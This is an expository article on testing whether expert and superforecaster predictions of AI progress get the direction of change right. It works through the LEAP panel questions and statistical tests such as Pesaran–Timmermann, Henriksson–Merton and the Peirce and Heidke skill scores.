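# Testing expert forecasts of AI progress for directional skill

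## What counts as the direction of AI progress

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) predict the best score a system will reach on a test, how much computing capacity the industry will build, or the year a machine will first do a particular task. The usual way to grade these forecasts is to measure how close they came. A directional evaluation checks only whether the forecaster got the sign of the change right. Economists have evaluated market forecasts this way for decades because an investor deciding whether to buy or sell a futures contract may care more about which way the price moves than how far, as Cook (2014) explains in a teaching case. Directional evaluation needs more care with AI than it seems to, mostly because "direction" has several meanings and a forecast can be right in one and wrong in another.

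### Who makes the forecasts

Some forecasts come from surveys of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known survey, which covers, among much else, the date of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. Most such answers concern dates decades away, so hardly any can be checked yet.

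Expert panels question the same people repeatedly and ask about shorter periods. The main one here is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer five or six questions about once a month and can win prizes for accuracy. The same questions go to 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Most of LEAP's superforecasters finished in the top 2% in some year of a forecasting contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public site, Good Judgment Open. Those contests dealt with geopolitics, so only resolved AI questions can show whether the superforecasters' skill carries over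 to AI.

On open platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers forecast on a running list of questions and build up a public record. Another platform began as CSET-Foretell and now belongs to the research organisation RAND. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who became one of its "Pro Forecasters", describes in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* how he started there after an estimation workshop. In September 2026 an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

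### What a question looks like

A usable forecasting question needs a quantity or event, a date, and a rule for deciding the answer. The resolution is the value or event finally recorded as the answer.

In LEAP's first survey, panelists forecast the best score any AI model would reach by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. They saw a starting figure of 19%, o4-mini's score as of April 2025, and the median expert forecast 75% by the start of 2031. The question will be settled by the score that Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, reports. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the organisers will pay for a run on the original set, and they may adjust a score if models turn out to have trained on the problems. These rules are particularly important for judging direction, because adding harder problems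 to a test could lower the best score even if no system had become worse.

In a later LEAP survey, panelists forecast compute (the processing power behind AI) in terms of the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, which draw around 100 megawatts or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a starting figure of 36 gigawatts for 2024 and a median expert forecast of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

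A milestone question concerns an event, such as AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. A "yes" requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the prizes. If humans found the proof with AI assistance, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof would probably have been impossible without it. The median expert put the chance by 2040 at 60%.

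### From a forecast to a direction call

Write $y_0$ for the baseline, the value of the measure when the forecast was made, $f$ for the forecast and $y$ for the outcome. The forecast implies a change of $f - y_0$ and the world delivers a change of $y - y_0$. Throw away the sizes and keep the signs:

$$\text{direction call} = \operatorname{sign}(f - y_0), \qquad \text{outcome direction} = \operatorname{sign}(y - y_0)$$

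The sign is +1 for a rise, −1 for a fall and 0 for no change. A forecast is a hit when the sign of the predicted change matches the sign of the actual change. The median expert predicts a rise by 2030 on both FrontierMath, where sign(75 − 19) = +1, and data centres, where sign(92 − 36) = +1.

A baseline can be out of date when panelists answer, or be revised later. The data-centre figure described 2024, but panelists answered in November and December 2025, so part of the rise they were forecasting had probably already happened, and a call of "up" was partly a statement about the past. LEAP panelists who forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI assists saw a baseline of 2%, but a later version of the underlying study implied about 4.1%. A forecast of 3% would be a call of "up" against the original figure and "down" against the revised one. The fair way to classify a call is to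 use the baseline the forecaster saw, but the outcome has to be compared with a baseline measured in the same way as the outcome. If the forecast falls between the two baselines, the question is a bad test of direction.

Milestones need a different reference value, a probability of one half. Before the event the baseline is "has not happened", and no probability lies below zero, so a comparison with the baseline could never produce a call of "down". Compared with one half, the median expert's 60% becomes "yes, by 2040", and the forecasts of the quarter of experts who gave less than 30% become "no". If the forecast is a date, it is compared with a stated date, and the call is "earlier" or "later".

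Most panel forecasts are medians or ranges, since LEAP asks each forecaster for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A median above the baseline means that the forecaster gives at least even odds to a rise, so the median directly gives the predicted direction. The mean can give a different one. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance that a measure falls from 100 to 95 and a 40% chance that it rises to 150. The median is 95, which predicts a fall, although the mean of 117 predicts a rise. An evaluator can reasonably use either, but has to choose one before looking at the outcomes.

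Converting a forecast into a direction discards the expert's confidence and the size of the expected change. The valuation per employee of top AI companies was 14.2 million dollars in late 2025. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the 2026 figure would be 13 million or less, and so at least a 25% chance of a fall, and a 25% chance that it would be 21 million or more. Any median above 14.2 million still becomes "up", the same result as for the FrontierMath forecast, where three quarters of experts had central forecasts of at least 60% against a baseline of 19%. The median expert also expects people with at most a year's experience to make up 7.8% of new hires at large technology companies at the end of 2040, against about 7% now. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as staying close to the current level, which is surely what the experts meant, but the formula returns "up".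 A later section deals with changes too small to count.

### Four meanings of direction

All comparisons so far have been between the forecast and the baseline, $y_0$. Replacing $y_0$ with another reference value changes what the two formulas measure.

Direction can also be measured against a trend. If $T$ is the value the measure would reach by continuing as before, then sign($f - T$) is a call of "faster" or "slower". METR (2025), from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a study of this type, in which experts and superforecasters gave probabilities that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would accelerate three-fold. Even when they assumed that AI systems were already beating human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the median was only 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Someone who gives a low probability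 here may still expect compute to grow enormously. The weakness of this definition is that somebody has to choose the curve that gives $T$. Heim says he asks himself of any trend whether it is linear or exponential, and the answer can change the call. If a measure went from 10 to 20 last year, it will reach 30 next year if growth is linear and 40 if it doubles again, so a forecast of 35 is "faster" than the linear trend but "slower" than the exponential one.

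Other forecasters' predictions can also serve as the reference value. In spring 2026, LEAP panelists forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the best model completes with 80% success. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. All three groups predicted an increase from the baseline of 1.5 hours, so using the baseline as the reference doesn't distinguish them. They differed on when the horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Relative to the expert median, superforecasters predicted "earlier" and the public "later", and an outcome could prove one of those predictions wrong.

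Finally, "direction" can mean which way a forecaster's own estimate moves, as when people say that AI timelines are getting shorter. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, note that the survey median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. They treat the agreement of several forecasting methods on an earlier date as strengthening the signal, which seems too generous because the people behind those methods read the same news. The report adds that the wording of a question can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the whole revision, so the comparison depends on how closely the two questionnaires match. A change in who answers can also shift a median. The Forecasting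 Research Institute avoided that problem when it repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, by comparing only people who had answered both times. On a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

A revision from $f_1$ to $f_2$ is in the right direction if the outcome $y$ is on the same side of $f_1$ as $f_2$, that is, if sign($f_2 - f_1$) = sign($y - f_1$). The survey's move from 2060 to 2047 will have been in the right direction if the machines arrive before 2060, and nobody can judge it wrong until 2060.

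The four definitions of direction can give different results for the same forecast, as an invented example shows. The best score on a benchmark is 40% and has been rising by 10 percentage points a year. The typical forecaster expects it to reach 60% in a year. One forecaster raises their forecast from 52% to 55%. A year later, the best score is 45%.

| Meaning of direction | Reference value | Call (forecast 55%) | Outcome (45%) | Verdict |
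|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the baseline | 40% | up | up | right |
| Against the trend | 50% | faster | slower | wrong |
| Against other forecasters | 60% | below | below | right |
| Revision | 52% (own earlier forecast) | upward | below 52% | wrong |

A claim that somebody "called the direction of AI progress" therefore means little until it comes with a reference value.

### Direction, accuracy, calibration and bias

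Suppose a benchmark's best score is 7%, a forecaster predicts 12%, and the outcome is 50%. The forecaster got the direction right, but the error of 38 points is only slightly smaller than the 43-point error of a forecast of no change. The forecast was also too low. One low forecast doesn't establish a bias, but a forecaster who made the same error on a hundred questions would have a downward bias, meaning that their forecasts tend to fall below the outcomes, and would still have a perfect record on direction.

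Cook gives the reverse case. A series rises by 0.5 every period. Forecast A says it will fall by 0.5 and forecast B says it will rise by 100.5. A misses by 1 and B by 100, so every standard measure of error prefers A, and an investor who traded on A would lose money every time. (The series in this example never falls, so B's perfect record does not show that B could have recognised a fall coming.)

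A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen. Outcomes then fall below the 25th-percentile forecast a quarter of the time and below the median half the time, and events given a 70% chance happen in about 70% of cases. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about direction. If 70% of measures in a field rise, someone who gives every measure a 70% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished rises from falls. The opposite problem is also fairly common. A forecaster who claims 95% confidence and is right 75% of the time is badly overconfident but may still be very informative about direction.

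A forecaster has directional skill if their hit rate, the share of direction calls that match the outcomes, is higher than chance agreement. Chance agreement is the hit rate one would expect if calls and outcomes kept their own frequencies but were unrelated. A forecaster with a 70% hit rate therefore has no directional skill if chance agreement is also 70%. The next section gives the formulas.

Any such comparison has to allow for luck, usually by calculating a p-value, which is the probability that a forecaster with no skill would do at least as well as this one did. Suppose rises and falls are equally common and a forecaster gets eight calls out of ten right. Someone guessing by coin flip would get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.055, slightly above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. This is not the probability that the forecaster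 has no skill, which also depends on how plausible skill was to begin with. The p-value also doesn't measure how much skill the forecaster has. Getting 80 calls out of 100 right is the same hit rate, but the p-value is below one in a billion.

Murphy and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the gap between the experts' median of 75% on FrontierMath and the public's 50%. This is strong evidence that the two groups expect different things, but no evidence about which is right. A forecaster with no skill can also do better than a coin flip, because AI measures mostly rise. If a measure rises nine times in ten, someone who always says "up" has about a 93% chance of getting at least eight out of ten calls right.

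## Tests of whether direction calls beat chance

### Finley's tornadoes and chance agreement

Weather forecasters ran into the problem of lopsided outcomes in the 1880s. In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually over eight-hour periods. *The Finley Affair*, by the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996), collects the results for March to May in one table.

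| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 for "tornado" and 2,680 for "no tornado"), or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert thought Finley had wrongly treated "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult forecasts, when tornadoes were very rare.

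Finley's forecasts were still clearly informative, because a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, while tornadoes occurred on only 1.8% of all occasions. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado has a higher hit rate, but those forecasts are less informative because they can't single out any occasion as dangerous.

The same kind of table works for direction calls, with rises in place of tornadoes:

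| | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Called "up" | $a$ | $b$ |
| Called "down" | $c$ | $d$ |

Meteorologists call the four cells hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives. Many also use "hit rate" for $a/(a+c)$, the share of events that the forecaster predicted. The hit rate defined earlier is instead $(a+d)/n$, the share of all $n$ calls that were correct.

Let $p_y = (a+c)/n$ be the share of outcomes that were rises and $p_f = (a+b)/n$ the share of calls that were "up". If calls and outcomes are unrelated, an "up" call coincides with a rise in a share $p_y p_f$ of cases, and a "down" call coincides with a fall in a share $(1-p_y)(1-p_f)$. Chance agreement is the sum:

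$$P^* = p_y p_f + (1-p_y)(1-p_f)$$

Chance agreement is the share of Finley's forecasts that would be correct, on average, if they were shuffled at random over the 2,803 occasions. An average of 1.8 of his 100 tornado forecasts would land on a tornado and 2,653.8 of the others on a quiet period, so chance agreement is 94.7%. His actual hit rate of 96.6% is higher. Shuffling changes nothing for a forecaster who never predicts a tornado, so that forecaster's chance agreement equals the hit rate, 98.2%. Chance agreement therefore depends on how often a forecaster makes each call, and it can differ between two forecasters who face the same outcomes.

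### The binomial test

Two invented records of 40 calls show how much this matters.

| | Record A: rise | Record A: fall | Record B: rise | Record B: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called "up" | 19 | 5 | 27 | 10 |
| Called "down" | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Both forecasters got 28 calls right, a hit rate of 70%. The binomial test compares this with coin flipping. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the evaluator tries to reject, is that every call independently has a 50% chance of being right. The probability of at least $k$ correct calls is then

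$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

For 28 correct calls out of 40, the p-value is 0.008, well below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The test uses only the number of correct calls, so the result is the same for both records.

Record B should not pass the binomial test. Its forecaster said "up" 37 times out of 40, and saying "up" every time would have been right 29 times. *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II* (Henriksson and Merton, 1981) compares a forecaster who always makes the same call with a stopped clock. A forecaster who always says "up" passes the binomial test whenever rises are common enough.

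A forecaster can also be right less than half the time and still be informative. Suppose 90 of 100 outcomes are rises, and a forecaster calls "down" before all 10 falls but also before 60 of the rises. The hit rate is 40%, which is above the 34% expected by chance, and all 30 "up" calls are correct.

Henriksson and Merton would allow the binomial test only where there is strong reason to think the forecaster recognises rises and falls equally well. The formula for $P^*$ implies that the test is also acceptable when either the outcomes or the calls split evenly between up and down. Chance agreement is then 50% whatever the other split is, so 50% is the right comparison. This condition is seldom met, because few AI measures fall as often as they rise and forecasters' calls are usually unbalanced too.

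### Merton's condition and the exact test

A test that handles uneven base rates has to look at rises and falls separately. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the forecaster calls "down" when a fall is coming and $p_2$ the probability that they call "up" when a rise is coming. These are conditional hit rates, one for each type of outcome. Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. I*, derived the condition for such forecasts to have value to an investor choosing between shares and riskless securities:

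$$p_1 + p_2 > 1$$

After an "up" call, Bayes's rule multiplies an investor's prior odds of a rise by $p_2/(1-p_1)$, the rate of "up" calls before rises divided by the rate of "up" calls before falls. If $p_1 + p_2 = 1$, the multiplier is 1, so the investor learns nothing from the forecast and should pay nothing for it. This is true of the stopped clock, which always calls "up" and so has $p_2 = 1$ and $p_1 = 0$. If the sum is below 1, the forecasts tend to point the wrong way, and an investor who noticed could profit by doing the opposite.

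In record A, the estimated conditional hit rates are 19/26 = 0.73 for rises and 9/14 = 0.64 for falls, which sum to 1.37. An "up" call roughly doubles the odds of a rise. In record B, the rates are 27/29 = 0.93 and 1/11 = 0.09, which sum to 1.02, and an "up" call raises the odds of a rise by about 2%.

These are estimates from 40 calls, so they could exceed 1 by luck. The null hypothesis of the Henriksson–Merton test is that the true sum is 1, which means that the calls are independent of the outcomes. Under that hypothesis, the "down" calls are like cards that somebody draws blindly from a deck. Record A's deck has 40 cards, of which 14 are falls, and the forecaster drew 16 of them by calling "down". With $N_1$ falls, $N_2$ rises and $m$ "down" calls, the probability that exactly $x$ of the "down" calls land on falls is

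$$\Pr(x) = \binom{N_1}{x}\binom{N_2}{m-x} \bigg/ \binom{N_1+N_2}{m}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution. The unobserved $p_1$ and $p_2$ have dropped out, so the evaluator can calculate it from counts alone. This calculation is known as Fisher's exact test.

The forecaster predicted 16 falls in record A, and nine of them happened. Sixteen outcomes picked at random from that record would include 5.6 falls on average, and the probability of nine or more is 0.025. In record B, which had 11 falls, the forecaster predicted only three, and one happened. Three outcomes picked at random would include at least one fall 63% of the time.

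Record B also shows that a forecaster who rarely calls "down" produces little evidence about their skill. If two of the three "down" calls had been right, the p-value would still have been 0.18. The record would have passed the test only if all three had been right, which would have given a p-value of 0.017.

These p-values are one-tailed, meaning they count only results at least as good as the one observed. Henriksson and Merton defend this by arguing that anyone whose forecasts were systematically wrong would notice and reverse them. That assumption seems less safe for AI questions that take years to resolve, because forecasters have little chance to notice their errors. A one-tailed test is still appropriate when the evaluator only wants to know whether a forecaster did better than chance.

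### The Pesaran–Timmermann statistic

Economists more often use a test from Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, who applied it to surveys in which British and French manufacturers reported what they expected to happen to prices and demand. It starts from the hit rate, $\hat P$, and its null hypothesis is that the true hit rate equals chance agreement. The statistic is the gap between them divided by an estimate of the gap's standard error:

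$$S_n = \frac{\hat P - P^*}{\sqrt{V(\hat P) - V(P^*)}}$$

The two variances are

$$V(\hat P) = \frac{P^*(1-P^*)}{n}$$

$$V(P^*) = \frac{(2p_y-1)^2\, p_f(1-p_f) + (2p_f-1)^2\, p_y(1-p_y)}{n} + \frac{4\,p_y p_f(1-p_y)(1-p_f)}{n^2}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and $n$ is large, $S_n$ follows approximately a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test.

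The second variance is subtracted because $\hat P$ and $P^*$ are closely related. Under the null hypothesis, both estimate the same hit rate, and $P^*$ does so more precisely. The variance of their difference is then the difference of their variances, rather than the sum, as it would be for unrelated estimates. *Directional Accuracy Tests*, part of the documentation for the R package tstests, therefore classes this as a Hausman-type test, after the economist who made the method famous.

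For record A, $p_y$ = 26/40 = 0.65 and $p_f$ = 24/40 = 0.60.

$$P^* = 0.65 \times 0.60 + 0.35 \times 0.40 = 0.53$$

$$V(\hat P) = \frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{40} = 0.00623$$

$$V(P^*) = \frac{0.0216 + 0.0091}{40} + \frac{0.2184}{1600} = 0.00090$$

$$S_n = \frac{0.70 - 0.53}{\sqrt{0.00623 - 0.00090}} = \frac{0.17}{0.0730} = 2.33$$

For record B, $p_y$ = 29/40 = 0.725 and $p_f$ = 37/40 = 0.925.

$$P^* = 0.725 \times 0.925 + 0.275 \times 0.075 = 0.691$$

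$$V(\hat P) = \frac{0.691 \times 0.309}{40} = 0.00534$$

$$V(P^*) = \frac{0.0140 + 0.1440}{40} + \frac{0.0553}{1600} = 0.00399$$

$$S_n = \frac{0.70 - 0.69125}{\sqrt{0.00534 - 0.00399}} = \frac{0.00875}{0.0367} = 0.24$$

Forecasters A and B each got 28 of 40 calls right. Chance alone would have given A 21.2 correct calls and B 27.65, so A beat chance by 6.8 calls and B by 0.35.

The variance formula is less complicated than it looks. A few lines of algebra reduce the whole expression under the square root to $4p_y(1-p_y)p_f(1-p_f)(n-1)/n^2$. If $r$ is the ordinary correlation between calls and outcomes, with each "up" or rise coded as 1 and each "down" or fall as 0, then

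$$S_n = r\,\frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For record A, $r$ is 0.364, and for record B it is 0.037. Writing the tests in terms of $r$ shows how closely they are related. For large samples, Henriksson and Merton suggest a normal approximation to their exact test, whose statistic equals $r\sqrt{n-1}$. The chi-squared test of independence uses $nr^2$. With hundreds of calls, all three tests give practically the same answer, except that chi-squared squares the correlation and so can't distinguish a good forecaster from one whose calls are negatively correlated with the outcomes.

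Pesaran and Timmermann note that independence implies their null hypothesis, but the reverse need not hold. In a table with two categories, the null hypothesis and independence are equivalent, because the hit rate equals chance agreement only when $ad = bc$, which is also the condition for independence. They can differ when "flat" is added as a third category, which a later section covers.

The formula also gives the highest value that $S_n$ can reach, which for 100 calls is $100/\sqrt{99}$ = 10.05. Cook provides a spreadsheet with two artificial sets of 100 forecasts. One has a mean squared error of 11 and a statistic of 0.75. The other has a mean squared error of over 44,000 and a statistic of 10.05, so all of its forecasts must have got the direction right despite their large errors.

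Some practical details can change a verdict. The documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, omits the last term of $V(P^*)$, which lowers record A's statistic to 2.30. This omission is harmless, but the function also reports a two-sided p-value by default, which doubles record A's p-value from 0.01 to 0.02. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test* notes that the statistic is undefined if every call or every outcome has the same sign. The test therefore gives no verdict on the stopped clock, whose numerator and denominator are both zero.

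Small samples are a more serious problem. Record A's statistic of 2.33 corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of 0.010, but the exact test gave 0.025. Part of the gap arises because the number of correct "down" calls has to be a whole number, while the normal curve is smooth. Ten correct "down" calls instead of nine would have lowered the exact p-value to 0.004, with no possible value in between. For record B the two p-values are even further apart, at 0.41 and 0.63. Sitthiyot and Holasut (2024), in *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, warn that the usual directional tests rest on several assumptions, including one about the expected number of cases in each cell of the table. In record B one would expect fewer than one fall among the "down" calls. With a few dozen calls, or very lopsided ones, it makes sense to report the exact p-value, which a computer can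 calculate instantly.

### The Peirce and Heidke skill scores

Skill scores measure how good a forecaster is, which p-values don't. The logician Charles Sanders Peirce proposed one in response to Finley in November 1884:

$$\text{Peirce} = \frac{a}{a+c} - \frac{b}{b+d}$$

The Peirce score is the share of rises called "up" minus the share of falls called "up", which equals $p_1 + p_2 - 1$. Merton's condition, which came almost a century later, is equivalent to a positive Peirce score.

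Peirce derived this score by imagining that an infallible forecaster makes a share $i$ of the calls and a random guesser makes the rest. If the guesser says "up" with probability $g$ regardless of the outcome, rises receive an "up" call with probability $i + (1-i)g$ and falls with probability $(1-i)g$. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves $i$. Finley's score is 0.52, as if he had been infallible on about half the occasions and guessing on the rest. Record A scores 0.37 and record B 0.02.

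The Heidke score measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a forecaster achieved. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I* (2016), a comparison of methods for predicting solar flares, gives the general recipe for such scores: take the accuracy of the forecast minus that of a reference, and divide by the accuracy of a perfect forecast minus that of the reference. With chance agreement as the reference this becomes

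$$\text{Heidke} = \frac{\hat P - P^*}{1 - P^*}$$

Record A scores 0.17/0.47 = 0.36 and record B scores 0.00875/0.30875 = 0.03. Finley scores 0.355. The score is named after a researcher who published it in 1926, but Murphy found it in an 1888 paper by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who declined to claim that it had any scientific value. Doolittle thought the success rates of such different kinds of forecast should not be averaged at all, and that subtracting chance from the average only made its worthlessness harder to see. He had a point, because no single number shows whether the errors were missed rises or missed falls, so it is a good idea to publish the four counts next to the score.

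The Peirce and Heidke scores are both zero for random calls and for constant ones. Both have the same sign as $ad - bc$, so they always match on whether a forecaster did better or worse than chance, but their sizes can differ a lot. Suppose forecaster A moved to a field where 95% of outcomes are rises and kept the same conditional hit rates, 0.73 and 0.64. The Peirce score would stay at 0.37, but the Heidke score would drop from 0.36 to 0.11. For this reason, *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a study of weather extremes, finds the Heidke score harder to compare across very different base rates.

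The Peirce score has its own weakness, which Stephenson (2000) demonstrates on Finley's table in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*. When one outcome is very common, errors on it barely lower the score. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, with the same number of tornadoes and quiet periods, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, while his Heidke score would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.23. On AI measures that nearly always rise, the Peirce score would depend almost entirely on the few falls. If a record has only two falls, the share of them called "down" can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

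Stephenson also shows that a forecaster can raise their hit rate by discarding information. Suppose Finley had flipped a coin every time he was about to forecast a tornado, and had kept the forecast only on heads. His hit rate would have risen to 97.4%, because "no tornado" is nearly always right. His Peirce score would have halved to 0.26, and his Heidke score would also have been 0.26. Rewarding forecasters for their hit rate therefore encourages them to make fewer of the unusual calls that would be most useful.

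Skill scores are estimates too. Stephenson gives an approximate standard error for the Peirce score:

$$\sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{a+c} + \frac{F(1-F)}{b+d}}$$

Here $H$ is the share of rises called "up" and $F$ is the share of falls called "up". For record A this is 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.68. Forty calls suggest that forecaster A has some skill, but they give almost no indication of whether that skill is slight or impressive.

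The next table puts the results together. The p-values are one-tailed.

| Test or score | Null hypothesis | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | every call has a 50% chance of being right | p = 0.008 | p = 0.008 |
| Henriksson–Merton, exact | $p_1 + p_2 = 1$ | p = 0.025 | p = 0.63 |
| Pesaran–Timmermann | hit rate equals chance agreement | 2.33, p = 0.010 | 0.24, p = 0.41 |
| Peirce score | none; zero means no skill | 0.37 | 0.02 |
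| Heidke score | none; zero means no skill | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Sitthiyot and Holasut object that scores of this kind don't account for difficulty. A forecaster who correctly identifies the only event in 400 cases gets a perfect 1, and so does one who sorts 193 events from 207 non-events without a mistake. Sitthiyot and Holasut's own index gives the second forecaster 1 but the first only 0.55. This is a strange way to account for difficulty, since they say that predicting something rare, like a financial crisis, takes extraordinary skill. The lower score makes more sense as a warning that a single success is weak evidence, and a standard error or a p-value can show that without changing the score.

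### Individual forecasters and pooled records

Most forecasters have made far fewer than 40 calls that anyone can check. In *Directional accuracy tests of long-term interest rate forecasts* (2003), Greer tested the one-year forecasts that a panel of economists made for The Wall Street Journal. Few of the economists predicted the direction of long-term interest rates significantly better than chance at the 5% level in a binomial test, but the panel's pooled forecasts did. The pooled forecasts also passed the Henriksson–Merton and Pesaran–Timmermann tests, which is more convincing because those tests account for rates moving in one direction more often than the other. Business and academic economists did about equally well.

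Most of the individuals may still have had some skill, because a test of one person's calls can easily miss it. Take a forecaster with a long-run accuracy of 60% who has made 20 calls in a period when rises and falls are equally common. Passing a binomial test at the 5% level takes 15 correct calls, and this forecaster has only a 13% chance of getting that many. This probability of detecting real skill is called the test's power. If the calls of 20 such forecasters were pooled, and all 400 were independent, the group would pass about 99% of the time. The few individuals who do pass aren't necessarily the skilled ones, since up to one in twenty people with no skill would pass too.

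That calculation assumes the calls are independent. Panelists who make the same call on the same interest rate for the same date are all right or all wrong together, so 400 calls may contain much less information than 400 independent ones would. All the tests above also assume independence, and a later section shows how far linked outcomes can distort their results.

Another problem is that a test pooled across different measures can reward a forecaster for knowing which measures rise and which fall, even if they have no idea when any of them will turn. Economists also pool measures, and *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023) uses a pooled Pesaran–Timmermann test across many series. Suppose that 20 questions concern a benchmark score that always rises and 20 concern the price of running an AI model, which always falls. A forecaster who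 knows only these two facts gets all 40 calls right. Chance agreement for the pooled table is 50% and $S_n$ is 6.4, which is highly significant. Yet on either measure alone the statistic is undefined, because neither the forecaster's call nor the outcome ever changes.

### What a significant result leaves open

With enough calls, any advantage over chance will become significant, even one too small to matter, so a significant result does not establish that the skill is large. Multiplying every cell of record B by 100 gives 4,000 calls in the same proportions. The hit rate is still 70%, chance agreement is still 69.1% and the Peirce score is still 0.02, but the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic rises to 2.35, slightly higher than record A's.

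Forecasts can have skill without being useful. Stephenson concludes that Finley's forecasts had skill but not necessarily value, because value depends on what each user stands to gain or lose. In record A, a fall followed 9 of the 16 "down" calls, or 56%. A company that would cancel an order for AI chips only if the chance of falling demand were above 60% would never act on these calls, even though they carry information. People in a town might reasonably take shelter after one of Finley's tornado warnings, although 72% of them were false alarms, because ignoring a real tornado could be deadly. Direction calls also leave out the size of a change, so a forecaster could pass all these tests by being right about trivial changes.

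The skill also may not last. The tests ignore the order of the calls, so 28 correct out of 40 could be 18 of the first 20 followed by 10 of the last 20. That forecaster did no better than chance in the second half, perhaps because their method suited conditions that have since changed. Splitting the record in half can reveal such a decline, but a test on only 20 calls has little power. A better check is to wait for new calls and test only those, leaving out the earlier successes that made the forecaster seem worth testing.

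## Why calling "up" proves little, and what to compare with instead

The Pesaran–Timmermann test cannot measure directional skill from a record in which every outcome is a rise. Forecasts of AI benchmarks produce such records almost automatically, because forecasters are usually asked to predict the best score any system will have achieved by some date, which cannot fall.

### The best score as a running maximum

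If $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ are the scores of successive systems on a fixed test, the state of the art after $n$ systems is

$$M_n = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

A better system raises the record score and a worse one leaves it unchanged, so the record can't go down. It stays flat only if no system released during the period beats it by even a fraction of a point, which seldom happens when many companies are releasing models. If each release has an independent 20% chance of setting a record, 20 releases will produce at least one record 98.8% of the time.

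The best score on a test would often rise even if the field had stopped improving. Suppose 10 systems have taken the test, 20 more take it over the next year, and all 30 scores are random draws from the same distribution. Each system is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that one of the new ones has it is two-thirds.

A recorded best score can still fall if the test or its scoring changes. According to Epoch AI, the developers of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, changed most of the tasks in July 2025. On FrontierMath, the starting score of about 25% for OpenAI's o3 model came from OpenAI's own evaluation, but the question was settled using Epoch AI's evaluations, in which o3 scored at most about 18.7%. If nobody had released a better model in 2025, the record would have shown a fall of about six points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimate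 for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% after METR changed its set of tasks. Such falls are not evidence about AI progress, so a forecaster deserves no credit for predicting one.

### Seven rises out of seven

A survey on AI progress in 2025, run by the website AI Digest, shows how little a perfect record can mean. It drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The respondents were therefore mostly junior and expected unusually fast AI progress, although some well-known forecasters also took part.

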